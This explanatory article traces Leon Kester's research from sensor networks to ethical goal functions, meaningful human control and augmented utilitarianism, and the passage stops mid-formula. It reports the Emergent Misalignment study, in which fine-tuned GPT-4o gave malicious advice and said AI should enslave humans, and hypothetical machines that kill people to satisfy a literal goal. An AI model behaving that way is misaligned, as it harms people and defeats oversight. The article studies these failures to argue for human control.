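# Leon Kester: A TNO Researcher's Path from Sensor Networks to AI Ethics

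## From nuclear physics to intelligent sensor networks, 1994 to 2017

Leon Kester is a Dutch researcher who works on the design of intelligent systems at TNO, the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research. He trained as a nuclear physicist and then designed networks in which sensors, computers and people work together. Around 2018 he began to study how people can give machines goals that reflect human values, and wrote about it with Peter Werkhoven, Nadisha-Marie Aliman and others.

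TNO does research for practical use and often delivers prototypes or finished products along with its reports. Its page *Intelligent autonomous systems* describes a department of about 40 scientists and engineers who work mainly on military systems, such as the automation of navy ships. They also work on civil projects, such as offshore robots and the control of heat networks. Kester's sensor networks belong to this field, and most of the worked examples from this period of his career come from the navy.

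Kester's doctoral research was on the atomic nucleus. In a simple model of a nucleus, each proton and neutron moves on its own in the average pull of all the others. The model fails at very short distances, where two particles act strongly on each other and their motions become linked. Physicists call this a short-range correlation. Kester (1994), in *Investigation of short range correlations in 12 C*, a thesis at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, studied it in carbon-12 by firing electrons at the nucleus and knocking out one or two protons. If an electron hits one member of a linked pair, the partner should fly out too, so the rate at which pairs emerge is evidence of the link. Other processes can also eject two protons, so physicists have to calculate their share first. A related article in *Physical Review Letters*, *Short-range nucleon-nucleon correlations investigated with the reaction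 12C(e,e'pp)*, compared measurements with such calculations and found that short-range correlations could largely account for the proton pairs from the outer shell of carbon-12. The library record of the thesis names the author as Leonardus Johannes Hubertus Maria Kester. The initials match those of "L.J.H.M. Kester", a co-author of the TNO report *Designing Intelligent Systems* (van Rest, Bastiaans and colleagues, 2010), and the TNO researcher says his doctorate was in nuclear physics.

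### A model for people and machines in one network

By 2006 Kester was working on how to design systems in which radars, cameras, computers and people work together. Better networks allowed them to coordinate over larger areas and in less time. Engineers in robotics, command and control, and sensor fusion (combining readings from several sensors) each had methods for designing part of such a system, but the methods rested on different ideas of what an intelligent system is. At a conference that year Kester presented a model meant to cover the whole system, called "networked adaptive interactive hybrid systems" (NAIHS). *Designing Networked Adaptive Interactive Hybrid Systems* (Kester, 2008) compared the model with the approaches of several research fields and revised it. *Method for Designing Networking Adaptive Interactive Hybrid Systems* (Kester, 2010) then proposed a top-down method for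 designing such systems.

Designers who use the model begin with functions and leave open who or what performs them. *Augmented Teams* (2009), by Van Rijn, Neef and colleagues, who worked with Kester's model at TNO, explains why with the example of a camera that sees poorly in the dark. A designer who starts from the camera may lower the demands on the whole system to suit it, while one who starts from the function "keep watching this room" can consider other solutions, such as a person who turns on the lights. A program, a person or several of them together can perform a function such as recognising an object, as long as they do it well enough. Designers may still reserve a function for a human operator when someone has to be accountable for it.

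The model sorts these functions by how far they are from the raw data. Its four levels of assessment come from the Joint Directors of Laboratories, an American defence body that drew up a widely used scheme for data fusion. Each level of assessment, which builds up knowledge, is paired with a level of management, which turns knowledge into action. Kester's slides for a 2012 talk in Eindhoven, *Optimising Shared Awareness in Communication Constraint Sensor Networks*, set out these levels as follows.

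| Level | What assessment works out | Matching management function |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | What the raw radar or camera readings contain | Signal generation |
| Object | Where an object is, where it is going and what it is | Actuator scheduling |
| Situation | How the objects relate to one another | Resource allocation |
| Impact | What the situation means for the system's goals | Action planning |

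Data travel up through the levels and requests travel down. In *Utility and cost evaluation for shared awareness*, a University of Amsterdam doctoral thesis that Kester co-supervised, Van Foeken (2017) gives the example of ships watching for danger. To judge the danger, the impact level requests an account of the situation from the situation level. The situation level then requests the paths of nearby aircraft from the object level, which requests radar detections from the signal level. Some older designs had the same levels but tied each one to a fixed scale, so that a higher level always covered a larger area and planned further ahead. Kester's model lets designers set these separately, because a group of vehicles spread over 50 kilometres may need a plan for the next 50 seconds.

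A system of this kind also has to change while it runs. Kester describes an adaptive system as one that adjusts to its situation to reach its goals more efficiently, using internal management functions that either reorganise or optimise its core functions. Self-organisation changes which parts work together. Van Rijn and colleagues were testing this on an office floor fitted with smart cameras, where a coordinator and two mobile team members had to catch an intruder. If the coordinator hands the role to a colleague, the network also has to redirect information to the new coordinator. Self-optimisation keeps the same parts working together but improves what they do, for example by choosing which data to send.

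How much the model helped designers is hard to judge. Kester wrote in 2008 that it had proven its value in the design of distributed systems. Ditzel, Kester and van den Broek (2011) wrote in *System design for distributed adaptive observation systems* that its use had so far been demonstrated only to a limited extent, and they applied it to four prototype sensor fusion systems. Both papers came from TNO. Such a model is also difficult to test, since a good system might have turned out just as well under another one. The choice of which data to send is easier to quantify, and van Foeken's thesis tested it by simulation.

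### What a radar detection is worth

The thesis is about a group of ships that monitor the same airspace. Each time a radar picks up an aircraft, it produces a detection, and a computer joins successive detections into a track, which estimates the aircraft's path. Ships have traditionally built their own tracks and exchanged the finished tracks. Van Foeken argues that this works on the high seas but less well near a coast, where hills and buildings block the view and tracks break off. If the ships exchange detections instead, a ship that has lost sight of an aircraft can continue the track using the other ships' detections.

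Sending detections makes the link busier, because ten detections take up more room than the single track they form. Van Foeken aims for "identical shared awareness", in which every ship holds the same picture at the same moment and all can coordinate a response without further messages. A ship therefore adds a detection to the shared picture only after the other ships have confirmed that they received it, so a slow link delays all of them.

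To decide which detections to send, the ships use a utility function: a rule that gives each possible outcome or course of events a number, so that a machine can choose the option with the highest expected number. "Expected" means averaged over the possibilities, with the likelier ones counting for more. The utility functions in Kester's later work carry moral values, but the ones here deal in metres and seconds. They give the shared picture a number between 0 and 1 according to how useful it is. If a weapon needs to know a target's position to within 5 metres, the utility is 1 for a smaller error and 0 for a larger one. For general surveillance, where a rough position will do, van Foeken used a smooth curve:

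U(ε) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.02(ε − 120)))

Here ε is the error in metres. The utility is a little over 0.9 with no error, 0.5 at 120 metres and below 0.1 beyond 250 metres. The situation level sends this function to the object level as its request. Van Foeken excludes from the thesis the question of how a system should derive the function from the goals of a mission.

The value of a new detection is the utility that the shared picture gains from it:

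value = utility with the detection − utility without it

Both terms require an error, and calculating an error requires knowing where the aircraft really is, which nobody at sea knows. The ship instead uses a reference state, its best estimate from all the detections it holds, including those it has not shared. Van Foeken took the idea of comparing both pictures with a reference from earlier work by Velagapudi and colleagues on teams of cooperating machines. Many other methods measure only how much a detection changes the picture, so they cannot distinguish a large change that improves the picture from one that replaces one poor estimate with another. The weakness of the reference state is that a ship whose radar is consistently off will place a high value on detections that pull the shared picture towards its own error.

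The ship has only uncertain estimates of position, so the thesis averages the utility over all the positions the aircraft might have. In one example with the 5-metre rule, half of the probability in the old estimate lies within 5 metres of the reference, which gives a utility of 0.5. The new detection puts nearly all of the probability within 5 metres and raises the utility to almost 1, so the detection is worth about 0.5.

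The ship weighs this value against the cost of communication, which depends on how much of the link's capacity a message takes up and grows with every attempt to send it. It subtracts the expected cost from the expected value to get the expected reward, and sends the detection if that reward is above zero.

In an invented example of the rule, ship A detects an aircraft that has just begun to turn. The shared track is still based on a straight course and lies 160 metres from A's reference position. The new detection would reduce this error to 60 metres. On van Foeken's surveillance curve, the two errors have utilities of 0.31 and 0.77, so the detection has a value of 0.46. If the rule deducts 0.20 for each transmission, the expected reward is 0.26 and A sends the detection. If the aircraft is instead flying straight and the shared track is only 70 metres off, reducing the error to 60 metres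 has a value of just 0.04. The expected reward is then −0.16, and A does not send the detection.

Delay changes the sum. For requests that ask for timely information, van Foeken multiplies the utility by a second factor, which falls to one half after a delay of one second and almost to zero after two. Suppose that A's first message about the turning aircraft fails, and that a second attempt would arrive a full second late. The value of the detection halves to 0.23, while two attempts cost 0.40 between them. The reward is now −0.17, so A drops the message. (The example treats positions as exact and ignores the chance that the second attempt also fails. The method in the thesis takes account of both.)

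Value in this calculation can never exceed 1, but cost rises with each attempt. Van Foeken concedes that there is no mathematically sound way to put the two on one scale, so the designer uses judgement to choose a constant that relates them. If the constant sets a full-cost attempt at 0.25, a ship will try at most four times. A different constant would make ships communicate more or less, given the same radar data and the same request.

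### The simulations

Van Foeken tested the method, called Request and Constraint Based Evaluation, in two sets of simulated experiments. In the first, two ships with overlapping radar ranges tracked two hostile fighters that flew partly in straight lines and partly in loops. Messages arrived without delay, and only the bandwidth varied. Van Foeken compared the method with a simpler one that shares every detection belonging to a known track. To keep the amount of communication equal, the simulation limited the simpler method to a matching fraction of its detections, such as every second one. Van Foeken ran each method ten times, with the share of detections sent ranging from 10% to 70%.

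At every level of communication, van Foeken's method produced more accurate tracks, as measured by mean squared error, and its advantage grew as the ships sent less data. The ships updated the shared picture about 0.5 times a second when the fighters turned and 0.33 times a second when they flew straight. This explains the gain, because the method used the link more when the old track was becoming inaccurate. The result is believable, but the simpler method was a weak baseline. It discarded detections by count, regardless of their content, and almost any sensible way of choosing should do better.

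The second set had three ships, a link with delays and errors, and the utility function that covers both accuracy and timeliness. Standard communication protocols keep resending a failed message, but here the ship recalculated the expected reward before each new attempt. With a 75% chance of success per attempt, some detections were worth a second attempt, most of those that failed twice were not worth a third, and none was worth a fourth. When van Foeken lowered the chance of success to 60%, the ships sent fewer detections because the expected penalty for failure counted against each one.

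In these later runs, the ships adapted to the link as the designers intended. Van Foeken counted messages and rewards but did not compare the tracks with those from a standard protocol, so the runs do not show whether the ships ended up with a better picture. The first set did compare tracks, but under perfect delivery. No experiment in the chapter therefore measures how much accuracy the method gains on an unreliable link, the condition that motivated it.

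The thesis's second method, Adaptive Team Formation, decides which ships should share a picture of a given object. Choosing detections is self-optimisation and regrouping the ships is self-organisation, so the two methods cover both kinds of adaptation in Kester's model. In the acknowledgements, van Foeken calls Kester the inventor of that model and says the thesis could not have existed without it. Both men saw uses beyond the navy. Kester's slides list cooperative cruise control for cars, traffic maps and smart electricity grids among the applications planned for the following year, and van Foeken suggests convoys of cars that share sensor data.

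## Machines that assess themselves and goals set by people, 2018 to 2019

Kester's sensor networks worked in settings their designers could largely foresee: ships, aircraft and a link of limited capacity. *Telling autonomous systems what to do* (Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx, 2018) addresses the harder case of machines that operate in human society. In Computer Weekly's *AI in the Netherlands*, Peter Werkhoven, identified as TNO's chief scientist and a professor at Utrecht University, said that autonomous cars and weapons will not reach their full potential until their decisions include human values and they can explain their actions.

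Werkhoven and colleagues consider it unfeasible to direct a machine by writing a procedure for every situation, because the number of possible states and actions grows too quickly. As a rough illustration, suppose that 20 yes-or-no facts describe a vehicle's situation, such as whether the road is wet or a camera is dirty. That makes 2^20 possible situations, or about a million. Ten more facts raise the number to about a billion, and in each situation the vehicle still has to choose among several actions.

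The paper proposes that machines assess and manage themselves, so that they can handle failures and surprises as they arise, while people supply the goal functions. A goal function includes rules, norms, constraints and moral values, and assigns a utility to every possible outcome of the machine's actions. This avoids the explosion because a goal function is a formula, so it can score a situation that nobody listed beforehand.

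The designer of a sensor network can calculate how much an error of 5 metres matters from the weapon's requirements, but how to weigh a passenger's time against a pedestrian's safety is an ethical question that no such calculation can answer. Kester and his co-authors later used the term "ethical goal function" for a utility function that people write to give a machine its goals, and that includes their rules, norms and moral values.

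### Systems that monitor their own performance

Kester set out the technical side of the argument in *Deep dive AI*, a set of Dutch slides from 2018 that divides artificial intelligence into three waves: reasoning, learning and awareness. Reasoning systems run algorithms that people wrote for tasks such as recognising objects or making decisions. They are fast and transparent, but they cope badly with unexpected or quickly changing situations, and complex situations are hard to model by hand. Learning systems are easy to apply and good at modelling complex problems, but they are unpredictable, people struggle to understand how and why they work, and an adversary can mislead them. Kester also thought that they handled breakdowns and surprises poorly. Learning systems have since become much better at unfamiliar tasks, but explaining a trained network's decisions is still difficult.

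Kester's solution was to build systems that assess how well they are working and reorganise themselves accordingly, rather than to specify or teach all their behaviour in advance. He calls this self-awareness, in an engineering sense that implies nothing about consciousness. The assessment covers the machine's sensors, computing power and communications, and how far its reasoning and training will get it towards its goals. The idea extends the management functions of his earlier network model.

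A delivery robot with fixed procedures needs a rule for what to do when its camera fogs up. A self-aware robot would detect that its distance estimates had become less certain, calculate that it could no longer meet its safety goal at its current speed, and slow down. It would handle a scratched lens or a low sun the same way, even if its designers had thought of neither.

In 2018 Kester also published with Nadisha-Marie Aliman, a researcher at Utrecht University, about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities. They required such a system to assess and manage itself, and to report its findings and choices to designated people. They expected this to make the system more transparent, easier to control and quicker to recover from errors. The system would be more transparent partly by definition, because it has to report on itself, but its reports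 can be wrong. Van Foeken's ships had the same weakness when their own radar was consistently off.

Besides self-assessment, the two researchers wanted an outside "red team" to keep attacking the system after its release, for instance by placing it in unusual contexts to provoke unethical actions. They also proposed regular measurements of its abilities, a safeguard against harmful goals of its own, and training to help its developers recognise their own biases. They conceded that self-awareness does not determine what the goals should be, and that most of its benefits depend on the goals being good. On the last slide of his talk before the invitation to ask questions, Kester turned to the future and asked only how we keep control.

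### Meaningful human control

People debating autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, already used the term "meaningful human control" for what they wanted to keep. Critics' main objections were that the weapons might fail to tell soldiers from civilians, that letting a machine decide over life and death is wrong in principle, and that it might be impossible to hold anyone responsible after a war crime or a fatal accident. The campaign group Article 36 responded with the principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and morally responsible for them.

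The principle won wide support, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, pointed out that policy-makers and engineers had no detailed theory of what it meant. Having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because that person may do no more than press a button when a light goes on. Drawing on philosophical work about free will and responsibility, they proposed two necessary conditions:

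- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** people can trace the outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

A drone that attacks a truck whether or not children have climbed into it fails the tracking condition, even if an officer approved the attack.

In Kester's work, meaningful human control means that people, not the machine, set the aims of the machine's behaviour and can correct it and answer for it. The main human decision therefore comes earlier than it would if people approved each action. An officer who approves single actions judges each one as it comes up, perhaps within seconds. People who write a goal function decide how much each consideration counts, and their decision applies to thousands of actions. They have more time and can consult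 more people, but they have to anticipate what will matter. If they leave out a moral reason, it has no effect on the machine, whereas an officer looking at a particular target might still notice it.

### A framework for military missions

Kester and four TNO colleagues, including Elands and Huizing, worked out this kind of control for the armed forces in *Governing Ethical and Effective Behaviour of Intelligent Systems*, published in the Dutch journal *Militaire Spectator* in 2019. The paper begins with the faults of existing human control. Soldiers often have to interpret rules of engagement, the orders on when they may use force, sometimes under significant time pressure. Commanders tend to measure effort, such as the number of sorties flown, when they should measure effects. Software already performs some tasks, such as estimating collateral damage, and its designers influence the outcome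 by deciding which information counts as noise. With so many people and programs involved, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result.

The researchers considered building the rules of engagement into the machine. Such rules are easy to read, and it is usually clear when a machine has broken one. But the designers would need a rule for every situation, and where two rules conflict, someone has to weigh the consequences anyway. The researchers therefore proposed goal functions, in which each goal has a weight. Their example is a self-driving car that balances travel time, comfort, environmental impact and road safety.

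The simplest function of this kind is a weighted sum:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

Each u is the score of an option on one goal, and each w is the weight of that goal. In an invented example with two goals, a fast road scores 0.9 for travel time and 0.5 for safety, and a slow road scores 0.4 and 0.8. If time has a weight of 0.3 and safety 0.7, the fast road gets 0.62 and the slow road 0.68, so the car takes the slow road. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the totals are 0.74 and 0.56, so the car takes the fast road. Only the weights differ between the two cases, so whoever sets them has made the moral decision.

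For a military mission, the framework divides the work as follows.

| Who | Task |
|---|---|
| Legislature | Specifies the ethical and legal goals, including the laws of war, and keeps them up to date |
| Government and military authorities | Set the mission's strategic goals and its rules of engagement |
| Commander | Writes the mission goal function within those limits, and approves or vetoes the machine's plan |
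| Manufacturer | Builds the system and tests before deployment how well it performs on the goal functions |
| Courts | Judge who is accountable for unlawful acts |

The machine estimates the current state of the world, including its own condition, and predicts how each possible action would change it. It scores the results with the mission goal function, selects the best course of action and explains it to the commander. The commander approves the course of action as a whole, and can first ask what the machine would do in hypothetical scenarios. During the mission, the machine reports how well it is meeting the goals, and the commander or an operator can abort.

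Since a shot may miss, the machine also needs a way to score uncertain plans. Elands and colleagues mention using either the average utility or only the worst case. Suppose that plan A has a 90% chance of a utility of 0.9 and a 10% chance of 0.1, while plan B is certain to yield 0.7. Plan A is better by average utility, at 0.82, but plan B is better by worst case, because A could yield only 0.1. The article leaves the choice of method open, but that choice determines how much risk a mission may take with people's lives. If the manufacturer treats it as a technical detail, engineers will decide a moral question that, under the framework, others should decide.

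Anyone who overrides a plan that the machine derived from the goal functions is accountable for disregarding the limits set from above, and may have to justify the decision in court. This rule protects the legislature's decisions from a commander who dislikes them. But it could also discourage a commander from stopping a machine that is about to do something its goal function failed to rule out, which is when human intervention matters most.

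In the article's fallback for missions without an ethical goal function, the commander may write the ethical part under time pressure, and the legislature evaluates the choices. This gives the commander back the burden that the framework was meant to remove. For extra safety, the researchers suggest hard-coding some rules as "red lines", which may make plans less useful but would make the machine easier to understand and trust.

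The framework was a proposal, and its designers wrote that its claimed advantages still needed scientific validation. They planned choice experiments, in which researchers infer how much weight people give each consideration from their choices between alternatives. The basic problem was still open several years later, when Werkhoven (2023) again asked, in *Meaningful control of intelligent systems*, how people can effectively tell AI systems what to do.

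### Who answers for what

The table above applies a more general idea from *Orthogonality-based disentanglement of responsibilities for ethical intelligent systems* (2019), which Aliman and Kester wrote with Werkhoven and the American computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The paper places a machine's problem-solving ability and its ethical ability on perpendicular axes. Disentanglement of responsibilities means that society decides what a machine should aim for, while the manufacturer builds the means of achieving it.

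In many older systems, the aims are implicit in the program code, so the manufacturer's programmers have settled moral questions, perhaps without noticing. Changing the aims means rewriting the software. If the goal function is separate, a legislature can revise it after the machine has gone into service, and courts, campaign groups and foreign partners can read it.

The separation should make it easier to assign responsibility after an accident. Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist. If the car failed to detect the cyclist, the manufacturer is at fault. If the operator sent the car out after it had reported a broken sensor, the operator is to blame. If the car detected the cyclist and followed its goal function correctly, but the function gave too little weight to cyclists, the lawmakers made the mistake, and the main remedy is to change the function.

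*Transformative AI Governance and AI-Empowered Ethical Enhancement Through Preemptive Simulations* (2019), by Aliman and Kester, describes a socio-technological feedback loop in which society repeatedly sets goals for machines, observes the results and revises the goals. Suppose a city gives its delivery vehicles a goal function that weights punctuality heavily. During the first year, parents complain that the vehicles crowd the streets around schools. The council raises the weight on pedestrian safety, and the manufacturer installs the new function without changing the navigation software. The council reviews the results a year later.

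Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, compare these updates to elections, which also take place at regular intervals. In *Moral programming*, Aliman and Kester (2022) give the more basic reason that people can always be wrong about morality and cannot predict how their views will change. They therefore require any framework for controlling AI to be updatable by design. Such a loop corrects a goal only after someone has noticed the harm, and some harms are irreversible. As a partial remedy, their 2019 work proposes that people judge simulated futures, for example in virtual reality, before a machine acts in the real world.

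### Whether goals can be separated from abilities

All of this depends on being able to change a machine's goals while leaving its abilities intact. The word "orthogonality" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose thesis holds, with some caveats, that any level of intelligence could go together with any final goal. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) summarises the thesis and illustrates the danger with a household robot that correctly infers the nutritional value of the family pet but does not recognise what the animal means to the family. Making the robot more intelligent would not by itself correct its goals.

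In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong (2013) defends a qualified version of Bostrom's thesis but concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. For example, the goal of being an idiot is incompatible with some levels of intelligence. Disentanglement does not depend on such cases, because Bostrom's thesis concerns all possible agents, while Kester and his co-authors need only one workable architecture that accepts the goals a society might want to set.

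In another respect they need more than Bostrom does, because a legislature has to be able to replace the goals of a machine that is already in use. He claims only that each combination is possible in some agent, which could be true even if nobody could change a machine's goals once it was built.

Some designs allow this. The essay *Orthogonality is expensive* describes planning systems with three separate parts: a world model that predicts the consequences of actions, a reward function that ranks them, and a planner that finds the best plan. An engineer can replace any of these parts. This is close to the machine in the military framework. The essay adds that current learning systems are often less neatly divided. Some learn directly which actions bring reward, so the goal they were trained on becomes part of their learned behavior instead of being stored in a separate component.

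Large language models are a difficult case because developers shape their aims largely through training, which adjusts the same network that holds their skills. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then sometimes answered questions unrelated to programming with malicious advice or the claim that AI should enslave humans. This did not happen when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. A manufacturer who trains such a model in a narrow skill can therefore change its aims, although no lawmaker decided on the change.

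The best reply is that the goal function does not have to be inside the trained network. Aliman and Kester treat it as a separate model and compare it to reward modelling, in which one model learns to score behaviour and another system learns to get high scores. A machine could use trained networks to recognise objects and predict events, while a separate planner ranks plans using society's goal function. In his interview with Computer Weekly, Werkhoven similarly recommends "hybrid AI" that combines learning with explicit reasoning. On this view, the 2025 experiment is a reason to keep a machine's goals separate from its trained networks, and disentanglement is a requirement for designers to meet.

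The reply is sound but incomplete, because the trained parts would still influence the result. If a network underestimates the danger to pedestrians, the planner will choose a dangerous route even with a perfect goal function. Reward modelling also separates the goal from the system mainly during training, so changing the goal afterwards usually means retraining the system.

Manufacturers could check how well the separation holds by giving a machine several goal functions and seeing whether its behaviour changes as expected while its skills stay the same. The military framework already calls for testing machines on a variety of mission goal functions. Passing would be good evidence that the separation holds in the tested scenarios, but testers, like people who write procedures, face too many possible situations to cover them all.

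## Augmented utilitarianism with Nadisha-Marie Aliman, 2019

When a machine's goals are separated from its abilities, society has to write the goals, and a machine that pursues a badly written goal very well can do great harm. Kester worked on this problem mainly with Aliman, then a doctoral candidate in computer science at Utrecht. Aliman's personal website lists a bachelor's degree in computational linguistics from Saarland University and a master's from Stuttgart with a focus on adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs designed to fool a trained system. The joint papers likewise assume that attackers will probe a goal function for weaknesses.

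Aliman completed the doctorate in 2020 with the thesis *Hybrid Cognitive-Affective Strategies for AI Safety*. According to Utrecht University's *PhD defence* notice, the supervisors were Peter Werkhoven and Judith Masthoff. The notice does not mention Kester, so the joint papers are the clearest evidence of his part in the research. In the thesis, Aliman distinguishes current AI systems from hypothetical ones that could consciously create and understand explanations. Current systems can be kept under control but understand too little of human morality, while the hypothetical ones might come to share values with people but would be hard to predict. Aliman calls this tension the AI safety paradox. For current systems, people therefore have to state their values explicitly.

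### Goals that machines fulfil too literally

*Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) starts from the problem of perverse instantiation, in which a machine fulfils a goal as literally stated but in a way that the people who set the goal would reject. In an example from Bostrom, people tell a machine to make them smile, and it paralyses their facial muscles into constant smiles. In another, which Aliman and Kester adapted from Yampolskiy, the goal is to make all people flourish, and the machine kills everyone. The statement "all people flourish" is then true because nobody is left who fails to flourish.

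They find two mistakes behind such cases. One is choosing a bad measure. Smiles are a poor sign of a good life, and happiness is only part of one, so they suggest using psychologists' measures of well-being. One of these, PERMA, has five parts: positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. A person with a paralysed face is unlikely to have all five.

A better measure does not prevent the massacre, however, because "flourish" already stands for well-being in that example. Aliman and Kester call the other mistake the "perspectival fallacy" of utility assignment. The people who set the goal score future worlds like remote observers, by how well the inhabitants would be doing. When they picture the machine's plan, they call it perverse because of their present feelings about the path to that future world. They left those feelings out of the goal function. In a further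 example, a machine carries out a secret genocide until the few people left, who know nothing of it, all flourish. Those survivors would be doing well, but almost everyone alive today would reject the plan.

A search by name in a large preprint archive found no critique of the framework by other researchers. The objections below are the writer's own unless attributed to someone else. One is that the problems in these examples come partly from how the goal combines the well-being of different people. A rule that every living person must flourish rewards killing those who do not, and so does a rule that maximises average well-being. A rule that maximises total well-being usually avoids this, because a dead person adds nothing to the total.

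Aliman and Kester's example from population ethics shows where the total goes wrong. One policy leads to population A, with about 10 billion people and very high welfare. Another leads to population Z, with about 10,000 billion people whose lives are barely worth living. With invented welfare scores of 100 and 1, the totals are:

A: 10 billion × 100 = 1,000 billion

Z: 10,000 billion × 1 = 10,000 billion

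Under this rule, Z's total is ten times A's, and it would still be higher if each life in Z scored only 0.2. Most people would prefer A, and the philosopher Derek Parfit named the rule's result the "Repugnant Conclusion". Aliman and Kester see the perspectival fallacy here too, because the sum counts the welfare of future people but leaves out the repugnance that people feel now.

They then start instead from a society that already resembles Z. A policy that led to A would shrink this society to a thousandth of its size, perhaps through a genocide, and its members might well find it repugnant. How people rank the two populations therefore depends on which one they start from and how they would reach the other.

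### Scoring a transition instead of an outcome

Classical utilitarianism uses a function U(s′), where s′ is the state of the world after an action. Aliman and Kester replace it with Uₓ(s, a, s′), where s is the state before the action, a is the action, and x is the person who judges the change.

As an invented example, suppose s′ is a world of one million flourishing people. In one history, the population doubled from half a million over several generations. In the other, a machine killed nearly all of eight billion people. U(s′) has to give both histories the same score because the final state is the same. With Uₓ(s, a, s′), a person could score the first history 0.9 and the second −1.

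A defender of the older form could reply that the final state can include its history. If s′ includes the fact that the machine killed billions of people, U(s′) can differ between the two cases. Philosophers call this "consequentialising", and Aliman and Kester say they are not attempting it. Engineers who train machines by reward already use both forms, so the more unusual part of the notation is the x, which makes every score somebody's judgement.

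The x also matters for a mathematical objection to utility functions. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy a certain set of ethical conditions all at once. A simpler argument shows how such conditions can collide:

1. Start with A, raise everyone's welfare from 100 to 101, and add 9,990 billion people with a welfare of 0.5. This seems no worse than A, since everyone already there gains and the newcomers have lives worth living.
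2. Now give all 10,000 billion people a welfare of 1. The total rises from 6,005 billion to 10,000 billion and the inequality disappears, so this seems better still.
3. The result is Z. Anyone who accepts both steps has to rank Z above A.

Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018) states its conclusion for AI in its subtitle, "why your AGI should not have a utility function". Aliman and Kester, who thanked Eckersley for discussing the subject with them, accept that the theorems are sound and agree that it is risky to give a machine a utility function based only on outcomes. But they argue that the theorems do not apply to functions that depend on the mental state of the people judging.

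This is correct in a limited sense. Arrhenius's theorem concerns a single ranking of populations, and Uₓ gives different rankings for different people and starting points. But if we hold the person and the starting point fixed and consider only peaceful routes, that person's scores again give a single ranking of populations. Someone who finds all of Arrhenius's conditions convincing will still have to violate at least one. This is compatible with the framework, which records people's judgements without guaranteeing that they are consistent. The framework replaces the question of which population is better with the question of which change a particular society would now choose. Knowing what the society would choose may be enough to instruct a machine, but it does not settle which population is better.

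### The five elements of the framework

Aliman and Kester presented *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* at a conference on artificial general intelligence in Shenzhen. Their framework, augmented utilitarianism, is meant to help a society work out what it should want a machine or a person to do, given the aims the society has chosen. Despite its name, it is not a theory of what people ought to do. Five elements distinguish it from classical utilitarianism.

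The first is a scientific grounding for utility. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, judged an action by whether it tended to increase or reduce happiness. Aliman and Kester replace happiness with a measurable quantity that society chooses, and give well-being as an example.

The second element, mental-state-dependency, is the x in the formula. To support it, they cite research showing that people value how a result came about as well as the result itself. They also cite the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people about dilemmas involving self-driving cars and found "substantial cultural variations" in their answers.

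The third element is removing bias from the scores. People often choose things that do not make their lives better, so their choices, for instance in large collections of data, are an unreliable guide to what they value. Asking them to score imagined futures is also unreliable, because people are poor at predicting how much they would like a future. For this reason, people would experience a future in a simulation before scoring it, as Aliman and Kester had already proposed.

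The fourth element, self-reflexivity, means society keeps revising the function, and if necessary the final goal, through the feedback loop the two researchers had already described. The fifth combines several ethical traditions. Virtue ethics is concerned mainly with the person who acts, duty-based ethics with the action, and consequentialism with the outcome. Augmented utilitarianism takes all three into account, along with the people who judge them.

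### Trying out futures in virtual reality

Aliman and Kester describe how such a trial could work in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*. Participants would experience a transition as a film or an immersive audio story, or later in virtual reality. Meanwhile, researchers would estimate how pleasant or unpleasant each moment feels and add up the results:

simulated utility ≈ Σₙ ∫ Iₙ(t) dt

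Iₙ(t) is how pleasant person n finds the experience at time t, with negative values for unpleasant moments. The integral adds these values from the start of the simulation to the end, and Σₙ adds the results for all participants.

Simulations could correct some mistakes. A planner who has sat through a simulated evening on a noisy street may judge a new delivery route differently from one who has seen only a map. Aliman and Kester also cite evidence that immersive technology can increase some forms of empathy.

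But the formula partly brings back the narrow measure they had criticised, because it counts only pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Suppose a simulation of the secret genocide shows one minute of killing, which a participant experiences at −1, then ten minutes among the flourishing survivors at +0.5. The sum is −1 + 5 = 4, so the genocide gets a positive score unless the memory of the killing spoils the rest. If the designers show only the life of an uninformed survivor, the score is even higher. Whoever chooses the scenes and the point of view therefore has a large influence on the result.

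Aliman and Kester offer the measurement as only one possible component of well-being. They would also check a goal function after the machine enters service, for example by tracking society's satisfaction with it over time.

### Requisite variety and a function for society

The title of the "Requisite Variety" paper refers to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law that "only variety can destroy variety". To keep a system steady, a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it may face. A heater can keep a house at 20 degrees through the winter but not on a hot day, because it cannot cool.

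Applied to ethics, the law means that a goal function has to distinguish the cases that people distinguish. If a security robot's function counts only injuries, an attacker could get the robot to humiliate visitors without injuring them, and the function would rate this as harmless. Aliman and Kester call an input that exploits such a gap an ethical adversarial example. To find out which distinctions matter, they use Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray's psychological theory of dyadic morality, which holds that people condemn an act more strongly the more they see an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable victim. A goal function would therefore need information about the agent, the act, the victim and the culture of the person judging.

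They first write one person's score as:

Uₓ(s, a, s′) = vₓ(mₓ((s, a, s′), Bₓ, Pₓ, Eₓ))

The mental state mₓ of person x depends on the transition, on sensations from the body (Bₓ), on earlier experience (Pₓ) and on the surroundings (Eₓ). The function vₓ turns this mental state into a number. Taken literally, the formula would require everyone to rate every possible transition, and Aliman and Kester concede that this would not scale. For a particular domain, such as road traffic, they propose an approximation that also combines the personal functions into one for society:

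U_total(s, a, s′) = Σₙ Σᵢ wₙᵢ fₙᵢ(Cᵢ)

- U_total is society's score for the transition from s to s′ through action a.
- n stands for each person in turn, from 1 to N, the number of people taking part.
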